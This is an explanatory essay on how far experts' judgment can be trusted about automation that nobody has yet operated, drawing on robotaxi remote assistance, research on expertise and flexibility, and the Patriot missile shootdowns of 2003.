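# How reliable expert judgment is about automation that no one has yet operated

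## What is being judged when no one has run the system?

Organisations that plan to automate work usually ask people who have done it for years whether the new arrangement will be safe. Pilots, air traffic controllers, soldiers and drivers are all asked this before there is any operating record. How far to trust their answers is a question for human factors, the study of how people work with technology, and for research on expertise and forecasting.

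Remote assistance for driverless cars is a convenient case because it exists now but did not a few years ago. When a driverless taxi meets something its software cannot resolve, such as an odd road closure, it can send a request to a person in a control centre. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the American robotaxi company had about 70 such people on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one person for roughly every 43 cars. They answer requests but do not watch the cars, and the driving software can use or reject their advice.

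Before anyone had run the system, whom should a city have asked whether one person could safely look after forty cars?

Experienced drivers are an obvious choice of expert because they know what a school bus with its stop sign out requires and can read a busy junction without effort. They understand the junction partly because they have just driven up to it, whereas a remote operator starts without that context, from camera images of a street that may be in another country. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is around them and what is about to happen) differs significantly between ordinary driving and taking charge of a vehicle remotely.

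Fleet controllers, who run bus control rooms and truck dispatch, are used to dividing their attention among many vehicles and know how a bad evening affects a control room. But their vehicles have always had drivers who could look out of the window and sort out small problems.

Companies and researchers have drawn on both groups. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) reported that it had retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who held commercial licences, as remote assistance specialists. *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* summarises a study in which Kettwich and colleagues had thirteen people from German public transport control centres try a prototype workstation for remote operation. The participants liked it, which is useful evidence about the screen layout but very little evidence about how people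 would handle simultaneous requests for help from forty cars.

### Regimes and control modes

The city in this example would be asking about an *automation regime*, which is a particular division of work and authority between people and machines, together with the setting and scale in which it runs. If the authority, setting or scale changes, there is a new regime to judge, even if the code stays the same.

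Automated systems have different degrees of authority. Under *in-the-loop control*, the machine acts only when a person decides or approves. Under *on-the-loop control*, also called supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The crews of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had roughly this kind of job. Under *full autonomy*, the machine decides and acts with no person involved in the decision.

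Engineers often use a finer scale, such as Thomas Sheridan's ten-step list, which Dekker and Woods reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. The list starts with a machine that offers no help and ends with one that decides everything and ignores its supervisor. At the fifth step, the machine carries out a suggestion if the supervisor approves, which is still in-the-loop control. At the sixth, the supervisor has a limited time to veto. After that, the machine acts first and reports later, if it reports at all. Dekker and Woods complain that the list leaves out the hard part, how the supervisor is supposed to decide when to step in and when to back off.

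Waymo's arrangement is hard to place on any such scale. Most of the time the car is close to fully autonomous, since nobody is watching it. When it waits for a person to confirm that a manoeuvre is safe, it is briefly under something like in-the-loop control. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the car's level on the industry's scale depends on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or brings itself to a safe stop, it is at level 4, where the automation needs no human fallback. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably only at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over. An expert who had judged "a level 4 system" on paper might therefore have judged a different form of control from the one used on the road.

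A regime is most visibly new when the machine is given new authority. In a recent example, Bonk (2026) reported in August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the cars appeared to be running without human supervision. The streets were the same, but the person who used to catch errors was gone.

An existing system can also move to a new setting. Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day in September 2026, which brought it to 13 metropolitan areas by Herger's count (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Denver gets snow, and years of operation in Phoenix provide little evidence of how the cars will handle it.

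A new scale, or a new combination of familiar parts, is easier to miss because each part has a good record. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how its cars responded when a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. The cars could already treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request for a person to confirm. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. With a large fleet and a large outage, more requests arrived at once than before, a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

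### The envisioned world problem

Human factors researchers use the term *envisioned world problem* for the difficulty of studying work that does not exist yet, when the new technology will itself change that work. Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, ask how studies of today's practice can guide design when the design will alter "what it means to be an expert, and the paths to failure". They break the problem into four difficulties: plurality, underspecification, lack of grounding and overconfidence. Miller and Feigh later took up the same four in a study of human spaceflight, *Addressing the envisioned world problem*. Remote assistance has had all of these difficulties.

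*Plurality* means that several versions of the future system are in circulation at once. The former naval aviator who gives Waymo's account rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatch, because dispatchers actively monitor a flight for its whole duration. Aurora says its specialists give advice in the same way that traditional dispatch does for human drivers. Tesla's remote operators can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that draws on answers from seven companies. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) proposed that groups of remote drivers respond to simulations of what might happen seconds ahead, so that the car would have human answers stored before it needed one. A controller who was asked in 2020 whether "remote operation" was safe could have answered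 honestly with any of these systems in mind.

*Underspecification* means that each version leaves out much of what the work will be like. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, leaves some fairly basic questions open: how many vehicles one operator can manage, how many extra operators a centre needs when one vehicle requires a takeover, and how much switching between vehicles burdens an operator. Outside experts also lack some information mainly because companies keep it secret. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote operators step in, and outsiders cannot estimate the workload without that number.

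*Lack of grounding* means that a concept can depart from the evidence on how such changes affect people and work, or even contradict it. Companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator. The office responds by citing an incident examined by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. This one incident shows that the safeguard can fail, though not how often, and an expert who had accepted the assurance would have reasoned from a false premise.

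*Overconfidence* is advocates' belief that if the system is built, the predicted consequences will follow and no others. Hampshire and colleagues calculated that one remote driver could replace about 14,840 human drivers. They assumed that a tenth of vehicles would be driverless, that each request for help would take ten minutes, and that a car would need help once every 11,000 miles, the lowest rate in the company reports they used. On these assumptions, one remote driver could cover about 200 million miles of driving a year. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving at about that rate, four million miles a week, with about 70 people on duty for it.

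The comparison is loose because a nationwide pool of operators needs less spare capacity than one company's fleet, Waymo's staff also handle crashes and emergency services, and Hampshire and colleagues called their figures a lower bound. But these differences seem unlikely to account for the full factor of seventy.

The 2020 paper also anticipated that requests would cluster, because a fallen tree would stop one car and then the cars behind it. Rerunning the model to account for this raised the staff needed at peak hours in the New York area from 103 to 122. The paper therefore described the right kind of failure five years before the San Francisco outage, but its staffing estimate has not held up well.

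### Why the work changes

Automation tends to change the tasks it leaves to people, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out long ago. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) returns to her first irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may become. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rare and difficult tasks and less practice at them.

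Dekker and Woods describe Dutch steel plants that introduced automated process control in the 1970s. Supervisors could see little of what the process was doing. They often let problems grow because they were unsure whether a manual correction would interfere with one the automation was already making. Supervisors of the older plants had no reason to know about this hesitation, because those plants had no automated corrections to interfere with.

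A study of military drone operators tests more directly how well experienced people can judge a changed job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five operators, each with four to seven years of experience, monitor the technical health of five simulated aircraft. The operators compared each reading with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time, and needed about five minutes per aircraft. They found it exhausting and could not imagine supervising a sixth. The researchers then put all the aircraft on one screen and marked readings as normal, warning or fault, and the same operators handled ten. After a further redesign, which showed each aircraft as a single status icon on a map and alerted operators when one strayed off route, they managed 15 to 17.

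These operators were surely right about the paper checklist. But their judgment was off by a factor of about three as a forecast of how many aircraft a person can supervise, because they tacitly assumed the old display.

Operators judged better in a second experiment. After working with two video feeds, ten experienced operators thought that three might be too demanding. When they were given three feeds and a mission that combined guarding a building, tracking a vehicle and scanning a shoreline, seven of them gave up before the end. The limit depended partly on the tools. In a later, narrower task, single operators with better aids controlled three aircraft to watch one building and missed about 3% of the vehicles coming and going. The groups were small and the researchers were testing their own designs, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but it is plausible that operators judge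 well when the future job closely resembles their current one.

Some of what experts know about current work still applies to a new system. Miller and Feigh argue that the constraints on today's work will more often than not be present in tomorrow's, and that new physical constraints are comparatively easy to state. A signal between Earth and Mars takes from 4 to 20 minutes one way, and a flight controller who has never run a Mars mission can work out a good deal from that. Remote assistance has similar constraints. Smith notes that the cars could have received no help at all if a power cut had also taken down the wireless networks, which someone with no experience of robotaxis could work out.

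### Four different questions

"Will it be safe?" bundles together questions that call for different knowledge.

The first thing being judged is what kinds of failure will occur. Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning for problems including overwhelmed remote assistants and vehicles obstructing the road. Both occurred during the San Francisco outage. Smith and Wansley had not said when or how often such failures would happen, and for some purposes they did not need to, because a city can write a plan for stalled robotaxis without knowing when it will use it.

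A company deciding between 70 agents and 150 also has to estimate how often the failures will occur. The answer depends on quantities such as requests per mile and minutes per request, which come from operating the system. Experience with the old system provides these numbers only for that system.

A third question is when the system will be ready. To answer it, an expert also has to predict engineering progress, funding and regulation, and long experience as a driver or dispatcher gives little insight into any of them.

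Finally, someone has to judge whether the new system will be better than what it replaces. That takes an estimate for each system and some agreement about what to count. A robotaxi fleet might crash less often than human drivers and still block an intersection that human drivers would have gotten through. People who agree on every fact of the San Francisco outage can still disagree about whether robotaxis are better than human drivers.

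Answers about frequency and timing can take the form of probabilities, and researchers can then score them. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things to which a well-calibrated expert gives 90%, about nine in ten happen. The *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Say an expert gives each of ten city launches a 90% chance of a first month without a serious fault:

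- Nine of the ten go well: (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.09
- Five of the ten go well: (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.41

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25 in either case, which is better than the confident expert did in the second case. Calibration alone is a weaker test. When half the launches go well, a person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives the city no help in deciding which launches to worry about. An expert who gave the five good launches a 100% chance of going well and the other five 0% would get a perfect score of zero.

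Both measures need a series of forecasts with known outcomes, which don't exist for a system that no one has operated. If an expert gives a launch a 90% chance of success and it fails, the expert may have been overconfident or merely unlucky. A warning about a kind of failure is even harder to score because it usually comes without a probability. We can check whether the failure occurred, but an expert who lists enough possible failures will nearly always include the one that occurs.

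## When does experience make judgment reliable?

If an expert has no scored forecasts, an organisation can still ask how that person learned the job. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman worked out what to look for. Klein had spent much of his career promoting the intuition of experienced professionals, and Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree, but after several years of work they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of what mattered and that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional.

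### Two traditions

Klein belongs to *naturalistic decision making*, the study of experienced people in the settings where they work. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied commanders of fire companies, who have no time to list and compare their options. The commanders usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of something that would plausibly work, and imagined carrying it out. If they found a flaw, they adjusted the plan, and they considered another only if no easy adjustment helped.

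Nurses in neonatal intensive care could also detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers took them through specific cases and found a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with long experience on an adult ward might well have misread them.

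Kahneman's tradition, *heuristics and biases*, goes back to a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons, the formulas did better in 63, the human judges did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Kahneman had met the problem in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure, which he called the *illusion of validity*.

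However, an organisation can't use a formula to judge an unbuilt system. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A system that no one has run has no cases, so the organisation has to rely on someone's judgment, at least at first, and work out which parts of it to believe.

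### What good intuition needs

Both men accept Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. People can learn to do this well only under two conditions.

One condition for experience to make judgment reliable is a valid environment. *Environment validity* is how reliably the cues available in a setting predict what will happen there. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse. Public information probably does not show how a particular share will do, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. A valid environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but their skill shows over many hands.

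The other condition is that people have had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. Steel presumably weakens in fire in a regular way, but these firefighters have never been in such a fire, and they judge how long the building will stand from their experience with other buildings.

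People who advise on automation that no one has yet operated have had no practice at judging it, even if the environment turns out to be quite regular. Requests for help from driverless taxis presumably follow patterns, and after a few years a supervisor may be able to tell from the first ten minutes of a power cut whether a backlog will build up, but nobody has that experience before the service opens. Practice probably will help with automation. Long-range political forecasting is a worse case, since Kahneman and Klein think that large historical events are too complex for anyone to predict, however much practice they get.

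Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers reached opposite conclusions about experts partly because they studied different jobs. Decision researchers had mostly studied professions such as clinical psychology, where experts judge behaviour, while cognitive scientists had studied professions such as physics. In Shanteau's review of the evidence, the competent professions included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and chess masters. Stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. The tasks that experts did well tended to be predictable and repetitive, with good feedback and a subject that didn't change while the expert judged it.

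Judging an unbuilt system is a one-off task without feedback, and the expert has to predict, among other things, how people will behave. By these criteria, the task looks more like intelligence analysis than test flying, even when the expert is a test pilot.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between *kind* learning environments, which give clear and immediate feedback, and *wicked* ones, where feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late. In weather forecasting, a kind environment, forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment is the practice of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid.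 He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Feedback can also mislead by being incomplete. Managers see how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. A shopkeeper who sells out learns that demand exceeded the stock, but not by how much. Larrick and Feiler report that people in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they have training and are rewarded for accuracy.

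Operators of partly automated systems may have the same problem. If a safety driver takes over whenever a driverless car hesitates, a thousand takeovers will teach the driver a lot about when cars hesitate, but not which hesitations the car would have resolved by itself. The company needs to know the latter before it removes the driver. People can also misjudge work they do themselves, as software developers did when they estimated how fast they worked with AI tools.

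Some of the missing experience can come from other people. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students don't have to discover treatments by trial and error, because the profession has pooled its results. Similarly, knowing the accident record of earlier automation should help an adviser anticipate the kinds of failure, though it should help less in estimating how often they will occur.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

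Kahneman and Klein agree that experts who lack the relevant practice often don't feel unsure. A hunch from years of practice and one from a misleading resemblance both simply come to mind, and they feel the same. Confidence depends heavily on whether the information forms a consistent story, so people can be very sure of a conclusion that rests on thin, repetitive evidence.

Knowing more about a subject does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which information technology professionals and undergraduates estimated quantities such as the share of Americans who banked online, and gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower. Fewer than half of each group's ranges contained the true value.

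Plans for a new system seem likely to make this worse. Suppose an experienced controller reads a detailed operating concept, sees a demonstration and talks to three engineers from the project. These five sources agree, but they may all rest on the same design assumptions. The controller would be better informed about the plan but would have little reason to be more certain that it will work.

### Skill in parts of a job

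Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at only some of their work. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the norm. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

It is hard to tell where an expert's competence ends. In Kahneman's view, people get plenty of feedback on part of their job and carry the resulting confidence into the rest. An intelligence analyst, for example, soon learns whether a short-term judgment was right, but feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein is more hopeful, since the engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists he has studied typically refuse to answer questions outside their competence, perhaps because their mistakes affect them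 directly.

Klein also counts the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. This skill is important for an operator but may be less useful to an adviser. A fire commander can notice that a fire is behaving strangely because he is there to observe it. An adviser reading a proposal has no strange noises or odd readings to notice, and the proposal can describe a very unfamiliar job in familiar words.

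Questions that sound alike can also need different skills. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a financial analyst who can value a company sensibly but cannot reliably predict how its share price will change. Similarly, the drone operators in Porat and colleagues' study were right about the paper checklist but not about a better display.

Expert judgment can depend even on the form in which information arrives. Researchers gave doctors photographs of skin conditions, accurate written lists of everything visible in them, or the list followed by the photograph. Less experienced doctors diagnosed better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, with or without the photograph, apparently because it interfered with their usual way of looking. Skill can also be limited to particular tasks. According to *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), radiologists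 were no better than other people at visual search tasks outside their speciality. A remote operator who used to drive the same streets and now sees them through cameras has some of both problems.

### When the rules change

New automation often keeps a task that experts have practised but changes some of its rules. In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested the effect of such changes by having expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as unfamiliar names for the suits. Others changed the structure of the game, for instance by letting whoever had played the lowest card, instead of the highest, lead the next round.

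Novices had more trouble than experts with the surface changes, but less with the deep ones. Frensch and Sternberg argued that the experts' procedures had become automatic and were therefore hard to replace. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) describes a similar result from a study of tax rules, in which new rules interfered with experienced tax practitioners' reasoning and made their performance worse, while introductory students learned the rules quickly and improved.

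Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) note in *Inflexibility of experts* that bridge experts still outplayed novices after the rules were changed, though people often cite the result as if the experts had become worse than beginners. The experts' performance did fall more than the novices', which is a reason to expect a painful transition but hardly a reason to consult beginners instead.

Bilalić and colleagues also object that a card game with new rules is a new game, at which bridge experts are not experts. On their view, the experiment shows how people perform outside their field, not that they are rigid within it. This is a fair defence of bridge players, but it is less reassuring for an organisation that wants to automate, because a new division of authority between people and machines may well fall outside the expertise of the only available advisers, who know the old arrangement.

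To test how rigid experts are within their own field, Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate: a famous five-move pattern that every club player learns, and a less familiar one that took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. All the players saw the famous pattern first, then looked for something shorter. All six grandmasters found the shorter win, as did half of the international masters and two of the eleven masters. None of the eleven candidate masters found it. They were the weakest group, but still far better than an ordinary club player.

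The players who missed the short solution then got the same position with one bishop moved, so that the familiar solution no longer worked. All of them now found the three-move mate, which the familiar solution had kept them from finding before. Its presence had lowered their performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength, roughly the gap between a strong tournament player and an average one. They had searched for about as long as the players who succeeded, typically eight or nine seconds, so they hadn't failed through lack of effort. In related work that Trinh describes, players who said they were looking for a better move kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the move they had already found.

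The researchers also showed twelve other chess experts the solutions and asked them to guess how many players at each level would find the best move. They did this for the checkmate position and for four more ordinary positions in a second experiment.

| Players | Checkmate: experts' guess | Checkmate: actual | Ordinary positions: experts' guess | Ordinary positions: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
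| International masters (with grandmasters in the ordinary positions) | 86% | 50% | 97% | 92% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% | 89% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 59% | 0% | 73% | 35% |

These guesses bear more directly on automation than the chess does, because an organisation asks for the same kind of forecast when it asks its senior operators whether their colleagues would notice a problem and find the right response. The chess experts knew the game and the players very well, but they also already knew the answer, and apparently could not imagine how much the familiar move would keep players from seeing it.

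In a third experiment, twelve specialists in a particular opening saw three positions in a row. A standard plan worked in the first. In the second, one piece stood on a different square, and all twelve saw that the plan failed. In the third, that piece was still on the wrong square, but another change made the plan work again. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it. Only four, all grandmasters, saw that it worked.

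Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise, and their evidence from chess is good. The best players resisted the familiar solution better in all three experiments. But the grandmasters were more than five standard deviations above the average rated player, and few control rooms have many people that far above average. The rules of chess also never change, as the researchers say, so the experiments test whether a player can find an unusual solution to a familiar kind of problem, not what happens when a machine takes over half of the moves.

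Evidence from outside chess is thinner. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context of the problem. Only one senior expert handled the contradiction. In another study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication found the reverse. It would be rash to estimate how much experience reduces flexibility.

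### Routine and adaptive experts

Long experience seems to produce different kinds of expert. In 1986, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished *routine expertise* from *adaptive expertise*. Routine experts are fast and accurate as long as conditions stay roughly the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can predict the effect of changing a step and invent a new procedure when the old one no longer fits. For example, a cook who has made the same sauce a thousand times may be helpless without cream unless they understand what the cream does.

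Hatano and Inagaki thought that people develop adaptive expertise when their work varies, when they can experiment without serious consequences for failure, and when those around them value understanding as well as results. Many workplaces that now want advice on automation offer little of this. Air defence crews and airline pilots work under strict procedures, for good reasons, and can't try a different method just to see what happens. They may develop either routine or adaptive expertise over a long career, so years of service don't help much in telling the two apart. It might be more useful to ask them what a particular step in a procedure is for and what would go wrong without it.

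In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane offers a related idea, *cognitive entrenchment*, which is a high level of stability in an expert's schemas. A schema is an organised body of knowledge about how things in a field fit together, and frequent use makes it stable. Dane argues that not every expert has to become entrenched, because entrenchment also depends on the task environment and on where people direct their attention. Experts who work in a changing environment, or who spend more of their attention on things outside their field, should remain more flexible.

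This is plausible and fits the chess results reasonably well, but Trinh reported in 2019 that nobody had tested these two proposals. Trinh's study of healthcare professionals found that people who described themselves as humble seemed more flexible to others as their expertise grew. The sample was small, and being seen as flexible is not the same as adapting well to a new system.

A consumer study in Larrick and Feiler's review suggests a simpler safeguard, which is to point out that something is new. People who already knew a lot about a type of medicine learned less about a new allergy drug than people who knew little, apparently because they assumed there was nothing more to learn. When the drug was marked as new, the knowledgeable people paid attention and learned more than the others. Companies often describe a new automation regime as an extension of the current one, which may lead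 their most experienced staff to assume they have little to learn.

### What should carry over to a new system

The experiments above used chess pieces, playing cards and photographs of rashes. Applying their results to automation is an inference, and so is the sorting that follows.

Knowledge of physical limits should carry over best. A loaded truck needs the same distance to stop whoever is driving it, and an experienced driver knows many such facts that a designer may have missed. But what a person can do within those limits depends on the means of control. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* recounts a finding that crawling infants learned to avoid gaps they could not cross, but plunged over the same gaps when they started to walk. Adults are more careful, but a driver who can judge a gap in traffic from behind the wheel may still have to relearn how to do so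 from a screen.

Fleet controllers' knowledge of workload should partly carry over to a remote assistance centre. They know that trouble comes in clusters and that two urgent calls are more than twice as hard as one, which is good evidence about how such a centre could fail. But their figure for how many vehicles one person can handle depends on the tools they use now, as the drone operators' figure did.

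How colleagues behave under pressure should carry over too, since many of the same people will work in the new control room. Designers need to hear from someone who has watched tired staff approve requests without reading them. But the chess experts' guesses are a reason to ask operators what they have seen their colleagues do, which is probably worth more than their estimate of how well those colleagues would cope with something new.

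Operators' feel for early warning signs will probably transfer poorly to a new system, because they learned it from cues that the system may remove or replace. Their sense of how often things go wrong has the same weakness, because it comes from a system in which people like them fixed small problems all day. They often did so without recording it and perhaps without noticing, just as the neonatal nurses did not at first know what they were noticing. The old failure rate no longer applies once those people are gone.

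Rules of thumb are the hardest judgments to sort into those that will still apply and those that won't. A controller who says that nobody should look after more than a dozen vehicles alone may be drawing on a fact about human attention, or on years of answering calls from bus drivers. In the third chess experiment, most players kept rejecting a good plan for a reason that no longer applied. The organisation should therefore ask the controller for the reason for the rule and check whether the new design has removed it.

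## What did experts foresee about the Patriot missile system?

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. In 2003 its crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Eleven years earlier, an engineering psychologist named John Hawley had warned the Army about how it was using the system. Hawley had served as an air defence officer on older missile systems in the early 1970s, and he began studying Patriot later that decade, while it was still in development. Most of this account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), so the evidence for his forecast is mainly his own testimony.

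### Two modes and a borrowed logic

A Patriot crew watches *tracks*, objects the radar has detected and the computer has classified. In *semi-automatic mode*, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, which is in-the-loop control. In *automatic mode*, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is on-the-loop control. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a small step from Hawk, the Army's previous system of this class, but its automatic mode was a large one. Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's logic had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the US deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's operators gave permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable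 for a system that would intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, because there was little else there to hit by mistake and commanders would have tolerated a very high risk of error.

Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace shared with friendly aircraft, so it has far more chances to misidentify something. Much of the logic already existed, but these operating conditions were new.

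Hawley took part in a series of Patriot studies that ran until the Army fielded the system in January 1984. The early studies supported the view that automatic mode should not be the normal way to use Patriot, at least for defence against aircraft, because its logic was too brittle, although some people in the Army wanted it to be. *Brittleness* is the tendency of an automated system to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations that its design did not cover. A person with enough time and expertise can sometimes sort out an ambiguous track, but automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing and gave the crew few chances to influence a decision.

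At first the Army agreed with the studies, and in its guidance it told units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system anyway, because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

### What the Army learned from the Gulf War

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve each step, so the crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted with the results. According to Hawley, self-congratulation led to complacency, which led to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. Trust is warranted when it matches a system's demonstrated reliability, and the war had demonstrated less reliability than the Army believed.

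Even the record against Scuds was mixed. Outside scientists disputed how many Patriot had stopped, and in the last days of the war a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing*, an article on the role of software in military accidents, explains that the battery failed to intercept the missile because a timing error in Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran.

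Success against Scuds also had little bearing on the risk to friendly aircraft. Crews could learn from many Scud engagements how well the system performed when it had correctly labelled a track as a missile, but not how often the label was wrong. They had some evidence of such errors from stories of close calls, in which automatic mode had misclassified tracks and nearly fired on friendly aircraft. But nobody had shot one down, and the close calls seem to have made much less impression than the hits on Scuds.

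After the war the Army trained its Patriot crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. It had more combat experience with Patriot than anyone else, but almost all of it came from the use that automatic mode suited best.

The Army had good reason to want the mode. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. He objected to using the mode without considering how Patriot's setting differed from Safeguard's, and without preparing crews for a different kind of job.

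### Hawley's warning and Bainbridge's ironies

In 1992 Hawley was at Fort Bliss in Texas, home of the Army's air defence school, working on a project about automated command and control. He read the existing research on people and automation, compared it with what he knew of Patriot, and concluded that the Army would have problems if it continued to rely on automatic mode. He told the people who developed the system and its training, but by his account this had no effect. He then set out the argument in a working paper. The project ended late that year, and he moved on to other work.

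A version of the paper finally appeared as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*. It treats air defence as a form of process control, like running a chemical plant, and uses several arguments from Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

One of these ironies is that designers install an automatic controller because it should do the job better than a person, then ask a person to monitor whether it is working properly. That person needs considerable expertise, and displays designed for the purpose, to know what correct behaviour looks like. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can also make the readings look normal until it is too late to correct the problem.

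The first people to supervise an automated system have usually spent years doing the work by hand, and Bainbridge suggested that automation may be "riding on the skills" of these former manual operators. Their successors will not have those skills, and supervising the automation gives them little chance to develop them. A system can therefore work well for its first decade partly because its supervisors used to do the work themselves.

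Monitoring is difficult even for skilled people. Hawley and colleagues cite studies of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Even highly motivated operators struggle to monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers have tried to keep operators alert by making them write regular log entries, but people can do that without taking in what the entries mean.

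An operator who has stopped following events loses situation awareness in the short term, and will be slower to notice a problem and take over. Over months or years, the operator also loses skill through lack of practice. This loss of skill presumably makes the short-term problem worse, because only highly skilled people can quickly regain their grasp of a situation after an interruption. Regular simulator sessions help to maintain skill, although instructors cannot rehearse a fault that nobody knows about.

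Hawley's contribution was to see that these arguments, which are not specific to missiles, applied to Patriot. He could see this because he knew how the system's automatic mode worked and how the Army trained its crews.

### The two shootdowns

According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), US Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful defences against ballistic missiles. In the other two, the crews destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

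Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed crews to fire on such missiles in self-defence, and the crew fired on the Tornado.

After that, commanders apparently wanted a second check before firing. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could still select a target but could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

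Electromagnetic interference later caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post, which coordinated several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the batteries to be prepared but had not yet decided to fire. However, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so only the launchers' standby setting was preventing a launch. When the crews obeyed the order, the first available launcher fired.

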